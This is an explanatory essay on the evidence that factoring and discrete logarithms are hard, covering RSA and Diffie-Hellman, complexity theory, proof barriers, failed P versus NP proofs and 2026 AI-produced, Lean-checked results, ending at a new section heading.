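# Expert consensus, claimed proofs and failed attacks as evidence that factoring and discrete logarithms are hard

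## Factoring, discrete logarithms and what it means to assume that a problem is hard

Public-key cryptography lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages over an open network, and lets anyone check a digital signature without being able to forge one. Web browsers, payment systems and software updates rely on it. Each user publishes one key and keeps another private, which is secure only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one. In the systems that have dominated since the 1970s, an attacker would normally have to factor a large integer or compute a discrete logarithm to do this. Both problems look very hard for ordinary computers, but nobody has published a proof that either one is. Cryptographers therefore use the term "hardness assumption" for the unproven statement that no feasible algorithm solves a given problem at the relevant sizes. The evidence for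 it consists of failed attacks, theorems that settle part of the question, and the judgement of specialists.

### The two problems and the systems that use them

Factoring an integer means finding the primes whose product it is. For example, someone who tries dividing 2773 by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on reaches 47 at the fifteenth prime and finds that 2773 = 47 × 59. Computing 2773 from 47 and 59 takes a single multiplication. When the primes have several hundred digits, a computer can still multiply them in a tiny fraction of a second, but searching through possible divisors is hopeless. Better published methods are enormously faster than that search but still far too slow to factor numbers of this size.

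The discrete logarithm problem is to find x, given a prime p, a number g and the remainder when gˣ is divided by p. With p = 11 and g = 2, the successive powers of g leave remainders 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6, 1 and then repeat. The discrete logarithm of 9 is 6, because 2⁶ = 64 leaves remainder 9. An ordinary logarithm can be found by repeated guessing, since a power that is too large means that the exponent was too large. Remainders don't rise steadily with the exponent, so getting one close to the target doesn't show whether to try a larger or smaller exponent.

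RSA, which dates from 1977, depends on factoring. *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*, by Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, illustrates it with small numbers. The owner of the key picks the primes 47 and 59, publishes their product n = 2773 and keeps the primes secret. The owner then computes 46 × 58 = 2668 and chooses two exponents, a public e = 17 and a private d = 157, whose product 2669 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2668. To encrypt the message 920, a sender raises it to the 17th power and keeps the remainder modulo 2773, which is 948. Raising 948 to the 157th power modulo 2773 recovers 920. Anyone who can factor 2773 can repeat the owner's arithmetic and obtain d. In practice, n typically has 2048 bits, or about 617 decimal digits.

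Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which depends on discrete logarithms, lets two people agree on a secret number while an eavesdropper listens. With p = 11 and g = 2, Alice picks the secret exponent 3 and sends 2³ = 8. Bob picks 6 and sends 9, the remainder when 2⁶ is divided by 11. Alice then raises Bob's number to her exponent, and Bob raises Alice's to his. Both get 3, the remainder when either 9³ or 8⁶ is divided by 11. The eavesdropper sees 8 and 9 but neither exponent. Someone who can compute discrete logarithms can recover an exponent and use it to calculate the shared secret.

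Elliptic-curve cryptography applies the same idea to points instead of remainders. It uses the points (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b modulo a prime, and a rule that combines any two points into a third. Combining a point P with itself k times is quick even for enormous k. Recovering k from P and the result is the discrete logarithm problem for the curve. The best attacks on remainders exploit their being integers, which may split into small factors. Nobody has published a comparable attack on well-chosen curves, which is why their keys can be so much shorter. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, says that two 256-bit curves, P-256 and Curve25519, protect most connections not yet moved to newer algorithms.

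### Growth rates and key sizes

Complexity theorists measure an algorithm by how its running time grows with the length of the input, here the number of bits b needed to write the integer down. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if some fixed power of b bounds its running time. School multiplication takes about b² steps. Trial division, the method used on 2773 above, takes up to about 2^(b/2) steps, which is exponential: every two extra bits double the work. The best published factoring method for large RSA numbers, the number field sieve, lies in between. Its running time is roughly

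exp(c · (ln n)^(1/3) · (ln ln n)^(2/3)),

which grows faster than any polynomial in b and more slowly than a true exponential. Such a running time is subexponential, although some authors loosely call it exponential as well.

The table gives the step counts from these formulas, ignoring constant factors and using c = 1.92. The two polynomial columns are for hypothetical factoring algorithms that nobody has published.

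| Key length in bits | Hypothetical b³ | Hypothetical b¹² | Number field sieve | Trial division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 | 2³⁰ | 2¹²⁰ | 2⁸⁷ | 2⁵¹² |
| 2048 | 2³³ | 2¹³² | 2¹¹⁷ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 4096 | 2³⁶ | 2¹⁴⁴ | 2¹⁵⁶ | 2²⁰⁴⁸ |

At a billion steps a second, the b³ algorithm would break a 2048-bit key in nine seconds. The b¹² algorithm is also polynomial and would be a major discovery, but it would take about 30,000 times longer than the sieve to break the same key. It would be faster than the sieve only for keys longer than roughly 3,100 bits. An algorithm that takes 2^(b/50) steps is exponential, but it would break a 2048-bit key in only 2⁴¹ steps, which would take less than an hour at the same speed. Proving that factoring takes polynomial or exponential time would therefore not settle whether a 2048-bit key is safe.

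A recent attack in a neighbouring field shows that a large theoretical advance can still be impractical. On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a new quantum attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two newer standards that rely on neither factoring nor discrete logarithms. The attack runs in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. For theorists that is a large change in growth rate, but according to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, the attack would take vastly more steps than there are atoms in the universe. Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, calls it galactic, a term for algorithms that beat their rivals only on inputs far too large to occur in practice.

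Cryptographers measure the security of an actual key by the concrete amount of work that the best known attack needs. They state it as a security level in bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of that work. The sieve formula gives 117 bits for a 2048-bit RSA key, though the usual official figure is 112. For a 256-bit elliptic curve, the number of steps in the best published attack is about the square root of the number of points, which gives a level of 128 bits. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second performs about 2⁸⁵ in a year, so 2¹¹⁷ steps would take it a little over five billion years.

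These figures are uncertain. The value 1.92 for the constant c comes from a heuristic argument, and *RSA numbers and factoring* gives 2.77 as the smallest value with a rigorous proof. Using 2.77 in the formula raises the 2048-bit estimate from 2¹¹⁷ to 2¹⁶⁸. The time an attack takes also depends on hardware. Rivest and colleagues calculated that the best method they knew would need 1.2 × 10²³ operations for a 200-digit number, or 3.8 billion years at one operation per microsecond. At 10¹⁸ operations per second, the same number of operations takes about a day and a half. Finally, the definition refers to the best *known* attack, so a security level can fall as soon as someone finds a faster one, even though the underlying problem is the same.

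### Classes, averages and reductions

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Factoring belongs to NP, since one multiplication checks the answer. Whether P and NP are the same class is the most famous open question in computer science, but the safety of RSA is less closely tied to it than people often assume. A fast algorithm for any one of the hardest problems in NP, called NP-complete problems, would yield a fast algorithm for everything in NP. Nobody has shown that factoring is NP-complete, and there is a good reason to doubt it. If the question is whether n has a prime factor below some bound, the full list of prime factors proves the answer whether it is yes or no. Most theorists believe that no NP-complete problem has short proofs of both yes and no answers.

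America 2.0's *RSA Encryption* (2026), a news outlet's tracker of claims to have broken RSA, concludes that results about P and NP do not settle factoring either way. This is true of a proof that P and NP differ, because factoring could still be easy. But a proof that they are equal would mean that a polynomial-time factoring algorithm exists, although it would leave open whether the running time for a b-bit number grew more like b³ or b¹².

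P and NP also concern the worst case. A problem lies outside P if every fast algorithm fails on some inputs, however rare. An encryption system needs the stronger property of average-case hardness, which means that the attacker fails on nearly all keys that the key generator produces. Otherwise, many users could have keys that are easy to break, even if other keys are hard. Factoring a randomly chosen integer is often easy, because half of all integers are even and many others have small factors. RSA avoids these cases by multiplying two large random primes, and Rivest and colleagues added further precautions against primes with special structure. The RSA assumption is therefore about values of n chosen in this way.

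Discrete logarithms are better in this respect, because no case within a fixed group is harder than the average case. Suppose a program works only on randomly chosen inputs, and someone wants the logarithm x of a particular value gˣ on which it fails. Multiplying gˣ by gˢ for a random s gives gˣ⁺ˢ, which is a random input. The program returns x + s, and subtracting s gives x.

That argument is a reduction, a proof that anyone who can solve problem B can also solve problem A, so B is at least as hard as A. Rivest and colleagues used another reduction to show that an apparent short cut is no easier than factoring. The owner of the small key computed 2668 from the secret primes. An attacker who found that number some other way could use it to factor 2773. Subtracting 2668 from 2773 and adding 1 gives 106, the sum of the primes. The square of their difference is 106² − 4 × 2773 = 144, so the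 difference is 12 and the primes are 59 and 47. A similar argument applies to the private exponent d.

Neither argument covers an attacker who decrypts messages without learning d or the factors. Rivest and colleagues conjectured that any general method of breaking RSA would yield a fast factoring algorithm, but said they could not prove it. Factoring is enough to break RSA, but nobody knows whether it is necessary. Similarly, there is no general proof that an eavesdropper must compute a discrete logarithm to break Diffie-Hellman. Even a perfect reduction would not prove a system secure because, as Hurst (2026) points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, such proofs tie an attack on a system to a particular mathematical problem, and how hard that problem is remains open. In place of a proof that factoring is hard, the inventors of RSA noted in 1977 that Fermat, Legendre and others had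 worked on it for three hundred years, and that nobody had found a method that could handle a 200-digit number in reasonable time.

### Quantum computers

In 1994 Peter Shor, then at AT&T, presented a method that would solve both factoring and discrete logarithms in polynomial time on a quantum computer, a machine that computes with quantum states instead of ordinary bits. In *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*, Shor calculates that the number of quantum steps for factoring grows only slightly faster than the square of the input length. *RSA numbers and factoring* estimates that factoring a 230-digit number would take about three million operations with Shor's method, compared with 10²³ with the number field sieve. Shor's approach also extends to discrete logarithms on elliptic curves.

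No existing quantum computer is close to the size required. Recht, who doubts that anyone will ever build a useful one, writes that engineers have factored nothing larger than 15 this way. He dismisses a 2026 claim to have factored 21 because the group already knew the answer when it designed the circuit. Standards bodies plan on the expectation that someone will build a useful quantum computer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology intends to deprecate RSA after 2030 and disallow it after 2035. Whoever is right, the assumption that factoring and discrete logarithms are hard applies to classical algorithms, those that run on ordinary computers. Below, "hard" means hard for classical algorithms except where quantum computers are discussed.

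### Four questions that people run together

"Has RSA been broken?" sounds like one question. It covers at least four:

1. Does a polynomial-time classical algorithm for the problem exist?
2. Does a classical attack exist that is practical at deployed key sizes?
3. Has anyone found such an attack?
4. Will it become public by a given date?

Whether an efficient algorithm exists and whether somebody has found one each need their own credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. The first is a mathematical question whose answer is the same today as it was in 1977, while the answer to the second depends on what people have discovered and can change at any time.

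In defining security, cryptographers have run into the difference between an attack existing and anyone knowing it. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, and a good one should make it infeasible to find two inputs with the same output. Such pairs must exist because there are more inputs than outputs, so a very short program that prints one must exist too. Rogaway (2006), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, observed that an efficient attack on any such function therefore exists, though humans may be unable to write it down. The blog post *A footnote on collision-resistance* concludes that calling a hash function secure means that, as far as anyone can tell, nobody knows the algorithm. The same holds for any single RSA key, since a program that prints its two factors exists. Asking whether a practical attack exists is therefore meaningful only if the attack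 must be one method that works on freshly generated keys.

The four credences constrain one another only loosely. The credence that someone has found a practical attack cannot exceed the credence that one exists. An attack published by the end of next year must be discovered by then, but it need not have been discovered already. The existence of a polynomial-time algorithm does not imply the existence of a practical attack, or the reverse, as the b¹² and 2^(b/50) examples show. A person could consistently give 50% to a polynomial-time algorithm, 15% to a practical attack, 2% to someone already having one and 3% to its publication by the end of next year. These numbers only illustrate consistency.

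Factoring and elliptic-curve logarithms also need separate sets of answers. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, took part in the official warnings of December 2026. After those warnings, SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) inferred that there was a new weakness in some curves but no progress on factoring.

On 28 November 2026, America 2.0 rated the claim that someone had broken RSA "low" because nobody had published or demonstrated a method. The rating is sound as a judgment about the public record, but it is much weaker evidence about whether an unpublished attack exists, and no evidence about whether factoring is in P.

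Some RSA keys have been broken for a reason that has no bearing on any of the four questions. In 2012 researchers recovered the private keys of tens of thousands of network devices that had generated them with too little randomness. In 2017 others found a flaw in the key generation of Infineon security chips, known as ROCA, which made it practical to factor affected keys of 1024 and even 2048 bits. The hardness assumption concerns primes drawn at random from a very large set, such as the more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ primes of 1024 bits. The faulty devices and chips drew theirs from a far smaller or more regular set, so the assumption never applied to those keys. Although an attacker may not care about this distinction, anyone estimating the hardness of factoring has to, because 2048-bit keys in the news may have been broken through a bad random number generator.

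### Credence and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule says how far an observation should move a credence. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

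Suppose someone thinks there is a 2% chance, or odds of 1 to 49, that a certain research group has a practical attack on 2048-bit RSA. The group then announces that it has one but gives no evidence. The probability of such an announcement might be 60% if the group has an attack and 20% if it doesn't, since people also make such claims by mistake or for publicity. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 49 and the person's credence rises to about 6%. Now suppose the group instead publishes the correct factors of a 2048-bit number that a trusted outsider has just generated. The probability of that might be 30% if the attack is real and 1 in 100,000 if it isn't, allowing for a leak of the factors. The likelihood ratio is then 30,000, and the credence rises above 99%.

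The inputs are invented, but the calculation shows where people usually disagree. A confident tone is evidence only to the extent that it is less common among people who are wrong than among people who are right. Repetition is weaker evidence than it seems. If ten people pass on a rumour from a single source, the nine later reports were nearly as likely whether or not the rumour was true. Each of those nine therefore has a ratio close to 1, and multiplying ten ratios of 3 would be a serious mistake. America 2.0 avoids this mistake by never changing its rating because of a rumour, which is equivalent to using a ratio of exactly 1. That is a sensible rule for a public rating. A private estimate can change a little in response to a rumour, as long as it changes only once.

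## Why hardness has not been proved and how claimed proofs are tested

A proof that factoring is hard would have to show that every fast algorithm fails, including the ones nobody has thought of. Theorists call such a theorem a lower bound because it gives the least work that any algorithm of a stated kind must do. For discrete logarithms, strong lower bounds exist only for generic algorithms, which use nothing but the group operation. For unrestricted algorithms, nobody has published a lower bound on either problem that is high enough to rule out a practical attack.

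### The missing theorem

The weakest theorem of interest would show that factoring is not in P, meaning that every polynomial-time algorithm fails on some integers. RSA needs average-case hardness, which means roughly that for every polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomized one, the chance of factoring a product of two random primes eventually falls below 1/b, 1/b² and every other inverse power of the key length b. A theorem proving this would still apply only to sufficiently large b. A theorem about keys in use would need specific numbers. It might show, for example, that no circuit with fewer than 2¹¹² logic gates can factor more than one in a million 2048-bit RSA keys.

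Proved bounds are nowhere near such numbers. In 2022 Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang showed that a certain function of n bits needs about 3.1n gates, or about 6,300 for n = 2048. The previous record for general circuits was about 3.01n. No published theorem rules out even a factoring algorithm that takes only b³ steps. The theorist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions*, a 2016 post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the field relies on hardness assumptions because it lacks the tools to prove strong lower bounds.

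Any proof that factoring lies outside polynomial time would also prove that P and NP differ, because factoring would take polynomial time if they were equal. The question whether n has a factor between 2 and k belongs to NP, since one division checks a proposed factor. If P equaled NP, a computer could therefore answer it in polynomial time, and repeatedly halving the range would find the smallest factor. For n = 2773, the smallest factor is at most 52, because 53² is too large. The answer is no for k = 27, 40 and 46 and yes for k = 49, 48 and 47, so six questions identify 47. A 2048-bit RSA key would take about 1,024 questions. The same method works for discrete logarithms, with the question whether the exponent is at most k.

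The converse does not follow, because factoring is probably not NP-complete. The question about factors below k is in both NP and coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs, because the full list of prime factors settles it either way. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published a polynomial-time test for primes in 2002, so a computer can quickly confirm that the numbers on the list are prime. If factoring were NP-complete, every problem in NP would have short proofs of its "no" answers. Fortnow's example of an NP-complete problem, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), is to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A list of 300 names proves that such a group exists, but nobody knows a short way to prove in general that there is no such group.

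The NP-complete problems could therefore be hard while factoring is easy. Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that if P and NP differ, some problems in NP are neither in P nor NP-complete. Factoring is a natural candidate for such a problem, but Ladner's theorem doesn't show that it is one.

### Three barriers

Theorists have also proved that several familiar kinds of argument can't succeed. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, counts three such barriers: relativization, natural proofs and algebrization.

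Relativization concerns diagonalization, the oldest method for proving lower bounds. To find a problem that takes more than n² steps, one can list all programs that run in n² steps and define a problem whose answer on the i-th input is the opposite of what the i-th program outputs on that input. No program on the list solves this problem, but a slower program can by running the i-th program and reversing its output. The argument doesn't depend on how the programs work internally, so it still holds if every program can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that solves one fixed problem in a single step.

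In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay constructed one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them differ. As Gasarch notes in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), arguments that hold for every oracle therefore cannot resolve P versus NP. One oracle that makes P and NP equal solves every problem that needs only a polynomial amount of memory, including factoring. Factoring is easy with that oracle, so a proof that it is hard must use a fact about computation that is false when the oracle is available.

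The natural-proofs barrier concerns a more direct approach, finding a property that no function with a small circuit has and showing that the target function has it. This worked in the 1980s for circuits with only a few layers of gates. Fixing most of the inputs of a small circuit of this kind at random usually makes its output very simple. The parity function, which is 1 when the number of ones in the input is odd, never simplifies this way, so computing it with only a few layers takes a very large circuit.

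In *Natural Proofs* (1994), Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed why such arguments stop short of general circuits. A function of m bits has a table of 2ᵐ values. Razborov and Rudich call a property natural if it meets these conditions:

- No function with a small circuit has the property.
- A random function has it with a probability that is not too small, at least 1/2^(cm) for some constant c.
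- A computer that has the whole table can check the property in time polynomial in the table's length.

All the lower-bound proofs they examined for circuits with AND, OR and NOT gates used such a property. They then give an argument about discrete logarithms.

1. Suppose that a proof of exponential hardness supplies a natural property that no function with a circuit smaller than 2^(m^δ) can have, for some constant δ > 0.
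2. Take the discrete logarithm problem for numbers of k bits. Known constructions turn it into a pseudorandom function, which is quick to compute for anyone who holds a secret key. Anyone who can tell such a function from a random one without the key can compute discrete logarithms with comparable effort.
3. Set m to a suitable multiple of (log k)^(1/δ). The pseudorandom function has circuits of size polynomial in k, and for this m they are smaller than 2^(m^δ). It therefore lacks the property.
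4. A random function has the property with a noticeable probability.
5. Writing out the table and checking the property therefore tells the two apart. The time this takes is a fixed power of 2ᵐ, which is only quasipolynomial in k.
6. By step 2, the same work yields a quasipolynomial algorithm for discrete logarithms.

A natural proof that discrete logarithms take exponential time would thus produce an algorithm that takes far less, so no such proof can exist. This holds without any unproven assumption. A natural proof of the weaker claim that they take more than polynomial time would not contradict itself, but it would yield an attack in time 2^(k^ε) for every ε > 0. With ε below 1/3, that attack would be much faster than the number field sieve for large k. Cryptographers can also build pseudorandom functions from factoring, and the same attack would apply to them.

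The decades without a proof of hardness are weak evidence about whether factoring and discrete logarithms are hard, because the lack of a proof is about as likely either way. If the problems are easy, no proof of hardness can exist, and if they are hard, the most obvious kind of proof cannot exist.

Algebrization extends the first barrier. Around 1990, researchers found theorems that hold in the real world but fail for some oracles. They turned logical formulas into polynomials, with xy for "x and y" and 1 − x for "not x", and evaluated them at numbers other than 0 and 1. The best-known result, IP = PSPACE, means that a checker who can question an untrusted but all-powerful prover can verify the answer to any problem that needs only polynomial memory. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) describes a recent oracle for which such questioning can't even verify everything that a quantum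 computer solves quickly. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson gave programs access to both an oracle and a polynomial version of it. The theorems of the 1990s still hold with this change, but some of these oracles make P and NP equal and others make them differ, so the polynomial method alone can't settle whether P equals NP either.

Each barrier limits what certain methods can prove, but a proof can combine several methods. In 2010 Ryan Williams got past all three barriers by combining diagonalization with a fast algorithm for analysing circuits. His lower bound applies only to a restricted type of circuit, and its hard problems come from a class thought to be much larger than NP.

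### The separation of VP from VNP

The largest recent advance in lower bounds is algebraic. Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI published one later the same day. Theorists had treated this problem as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

The result is about two almost identical formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a square table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both formulas take every way of choosing exactly one entry from each row and each column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products. The determinant gives half of the products a minus sign, which makes it easy to compute. An algebraic circuit builds a polynomial from variables and constants by addition and multiplication. VP is the class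 of polynomials of moderate degree that have algebraic circuits of polynomial size, and it includes the determinant. VNP allows sums of exponentially many values of such polynomials, and the permanent is among its hardest members.

Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent of an n × n table needs circuits of size at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c > 0, which grows faster than any polynomial in n. OpenAI's proof gives the same bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known circuits for the permanent have about 2ⁿ gates. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that Anthropic's argument splits into two cases and handles one of them by diagonalization. Aaronson expects that this is how both proofs avoid the natural-proofs barrier.

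This theorem does not show that factoring is hard, for several reasons. An algebraic circuit can only add and multiply, and it must compute the correct polynomial for every input. An ordinary program can also inspect single bits, branch, and use methods that need only work on zeros and ones. Fortnow illustrates the difference with two similar questions. Deciding whether a two-layer logic circuit ever outputs "true" is NP-complete, but deciding whether an algebraic circuit in VP computes anything other than zero is easy, because plugging in random numbers almost always reveals the answer. According to Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026), a strong form of P ≠ NP would imply VP ≠ VNP, but no implication in the other direction is known. Computing the permanent is also much harder than factoring, since it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem, so even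 a version of the theorem for ordinary computers would leave open whether factoring is easy.

In the same week, OpenAI proved a lower bound on matrix multiplication, again for arithmetic circuits. It showed that its October method, which takes about n^2.25 operations, has the best possible exponent. Gasarch writes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that the possibility of such a proof had never occurred to him. Surprises like this are a reason to expect more lower bounds soon, though they are little evidence about whether factoring is hard. Aaronson raised his credence in P ≠ NP from 95% to 96% after the VP result. That change implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, and the ratio for the hardness of factoring should be smaller.

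### Whether P versus NP is still open

The question was still open in early December 2026. Fortnow wrote on 3 December that nobody has a good approach to it, and *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) listed it as open on 5 December.

No testable proof accompanied the claims during 2026 that P equals NP. The claims spread online as rumours about unreleased work at AI companies, partly because those companies were publishing other results so quickly. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported the speculation on 28 November and noted that AI had not publicly broken any widely used encryption. On the same day, America 2.0 said it had not seen a verified proof of P = NP.

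Specialists disagree about how long the P versus NP question will stay open. Basu and Sabin quote Aaronson as feeling that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far", whereas Fortnow doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime, whether from a person or a machine. One of Fortnow's readers objected that AI may soon do centuries of mathematical research in months. The reader compared the problem with the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, which also seemed hopeless because a proof had to rule out every possible arrangement. The objection is reasonable, since Fortnow's forecast covers a whole lifetime. But he and Aaronson both expect the answer to be P ≠ NP, which would not settle whether factoring is hard.

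A proof of P = NP would provide an algorithm, though perhaps a useless one. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a procedure that takes turns running all possible programs and checks their outputs. If any program factors integers in polynomial time, so does Levin's procedure, but the slowdown roughly doubles with each bit of that program's length. If the shortest fast program had 1,000 bits, the slowdown would be about 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Levin's procedure may therefore already be a polynomial-time factoring algorithm, but nobody could tell by running it.

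More often, people who claim that P = NP offer a specific algorithm, and critics look for an input on which it fails. *A Critique of Quigley's "A Polynomial Time Algorithm for 3SAT"* (DeJesse, Lyudovyk and Pai, 2025) gives such inputs for a proposed method of solving 3SAT, an NP-complete problem about logical formulas. One such input is enough to show that an algorithm is wrong, and readers can check it without taking a view on how hard P versus NP is.

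### Two proofs that failed

Critics can test a claimed proof of P ≠ NP, even though there is no program to run, by checking whether the same argument would also prove something known to be false. This test has revealed flaws in two of the more serious attempts.

On 6 August 2010, Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at HP Labs, sent colleagues a manuscript of about a hundred pages titled *P ≠ NP*. It drew on statistical physics. In random logical formulas of a certain density, the satisfying assignments form many clusters that lie far apart. Deolalikar argued that no polynomial-time algorithm could solve such formulas. His argument relied on a theorem by Neil Immerman and Moshe Vardi that describes P in terms of logic.

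Within days, specialists including Ryan Williams and the mathematician Terence Tao were raising objections to the manuscript on Richard Lipton's blog. One objection concerned XORSAT, a problem in which each clause specifies whether the sum of some variables is odd or even. Random XORSAT formulas have similar clusters, but the elimination method from school algebra solves them in polynomial time. An argument that infers hardness from clusters would therefore "prove" that an easy problem is hard. On 12 August, six days after the claim began circulating, the blog published a letter in which Immerman explained that the manuscript's logical part covered only a restricted kind of polynomial-time algorithm. No accepted repair followed.

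Norbert Blum of the University of Bonn was a specialist in circuit lower bounds. His 1984 bound of about 3n gates had been the record for general circuits for some thirty years. On 11 August 2017 he posted *A Solution of the P versus NP Problem*. It built on a 1985 theorem by Razborov, who showed that circuits with AND and OR gates but no NOT gates must be enormous to find large groups of mutual friends. Blum claimed that a refined version of Razborov's method also works when NOT gates are allowed.

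Within days, readers were circulating an objection based on a function that Éva Tardos had described in 1988. The method Blum was extending proves that computing this function without NOT gates takes exponentially large circuits, but polynomial-size circuits are enough when NOT gates are allowed. Blum's argument would also have applied to this function and shown that those small circuits don't exist. On 30 August, Blum withdrew the paper and acknowledged that the proof was wrong.

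A claimed proof that factoring or discrete logarithms are hard can also be tested without first finding the faulty line. The proof must contain an error if its steps would apply equally to any of the following cases. In the group of remainders under addition, the "discrete logarithm" of a number is just a quotient, which is easy to compute. Fast randomized algorithms factor polynomials over a finite field into irreducible polynomials. Shor's algorithm solves both of the original problems on a quantum computer.

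### Base rates and warning signs

The computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger kept a public list of 116 claims to have settled P versus NP, dating from 1986 to 2016. By the usual count, 61 conclude that P = NP, 49 that P ≠ NP, and 6 something else, such as that the question is undecidable. None has won acceptance. Because the two largest groups contradict each other, at least 49 of the claims must be wrong.

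After 116 failed claims and no successes, a simple estimation rule gives the next claim of the same sort a 1/118 chance of being correct, or a little under 1%. Suppose that claim then survives a test like the one with XORSAT. A correct proof always survives, so if one faulty proof in four does too, the likelihood ratio is 4 and the probability rises only to about 3%. Failing the test would have brought it to zero, so quick tests are better at rejecting proofs than at confirming them.

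Even so, the list is only a rough guide. Many entries come from people with little training in the field, and it can't include attempts that careful researchers abandoned before telling anyone. Blum's paper deserved better odds of being correct than the average entry. The list also stops in 2016, long before AI systems were producing proofs, so it provides no direct evidence about those proofs.

Aaronson has published two checklists of warning signs, one in 2008 for mathematical breakthroughs in general and one in 2010, after Deolalikar's manuscript, for proofs of P ≠ NP. The more useful signs concern content:

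- The author can't explain why the argument fails for XORSAT and other easy relatives of NP-complete problems.
- The approach conflicts with a known impossibility result that the paper never mentions.
- The paper proves no weaker results along the way, and known lower bounds don't appear as special cases.
- There is no clear overview of how the proof gets past the barriers.

Other signs concern the manner of writing, such as long passages on the philosophical meaning of the result. Such lists help busy readers decide what to ignore. In 2010, before he could point to the error in Deolalikar's proof, Aaronson offered to add $200,000 to Deolalikar's prize if the proof held up. The signs work because human authors who skip the usual checks have usually made a mistake, but skipping them is weaker evidence of a mistake when the proof has been checked in another way.

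### The Unique Games proof and what a formal check certifies

A proof that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 shows how the checklist can mislead. It settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture is about puzzles in which each constraint links two variables, and the value of one determines the value the other must have. In some of these puzzles almost all constraints can hold at once, and in others almost none can. The proof established that telling the two kinds apart is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

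The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reproduces messages in which Moshkovitz says the paper is so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. Its citations are often irrelevant, and it uses earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results don't block the argument. Such a paper would fail at least two items on Aaronson's lists. However, it came with a version in Lean, a proof checker, and the theorem is correct. Apparently no human had yet understood the argument when the paper appeared.

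OpenAI could prove this theorem without overcoming any of the three barriers. Showing that a problem is NP-hard requires constructing a reduction, not proving a lower bound on all algorithms. If P equalled NP, the puzzles would be easy, along with everything else in NP. Fortnow's *Open No More*, written the day after the release, says that none of OpenAI's results brings a resolution of P versus NP any closer.

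In Lean, a small program checks every inference in a proof, down to the axioms. If the check succeeds and the proof adds no axioms, the stated theorem follows from the stated definitions. Aaronson considers this much more certain than journals normally require. A reader can then skip the proof itself and concentrate on the theorem and the definitions it uses. These are much shorter than the hundred pages that contained Deolalikar's error.

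A person still has to check that shorter text carefully. Gasarch warns that someone may translate a theorem into Lean incorrectly, so that the program verifies a different theorem. For example, trial division factors a number n in at most about √n steps, which is less than n. If a definition measured running time against n itself instead of its length in bits, "factoring takes polynomial time" would be a true theorem with an easy proof, but RSA keys would be no weaker.

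Smaller differences occur in practice. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how slow algorithms for 3SAT must be. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) mentions that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper does. Both bounds refute the hypothesis, but anyone who relies on the formal check should quote the bound that Lean checked. Gasarch also reports criticism that a formal proof may not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Such a mismatch makes the paper a poor guide to the proof, but it doesn't affect the certified theorem unless the statements differ as well.

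The number of checked results does not measure progress. Maier describes a public project in which AI agents work on P versus NP and every claim must pass the proof checker Lean before it is accepted. After about twenty hours the project had 117 agents and 457 checked lemmas. Each lemma is true, but Maier sees no sign that the answer is any closer.

If someone published a Lean-checked theorem that factoring is hard, a reader would have to check which algorithms it covers, whether they may use randomness, whether it is about the worst integers or products of two random primes, and, above all, what it implies for 2048-bit numbers. A bound that holds "for all sufficiently large b", where b is the number of bits, might begin to apply only at a billion bits. Even a bound that applied at 2048 bits could be too small to rule out a fast attack. If it had the same form as Anthropic's for the permanent,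 2^((log b)^(4/3)), with base-2 logarithms and no other constants, it would grow faster than every polynomial, so the theorem would prove that P ≠ NP. But for b = 2048 the bound would be about 2^24.5, or 23 million steps, which a computer performing a billion steps a second would finish in a fortieth of a second.

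## Proofs of hardness that hold only under a condition

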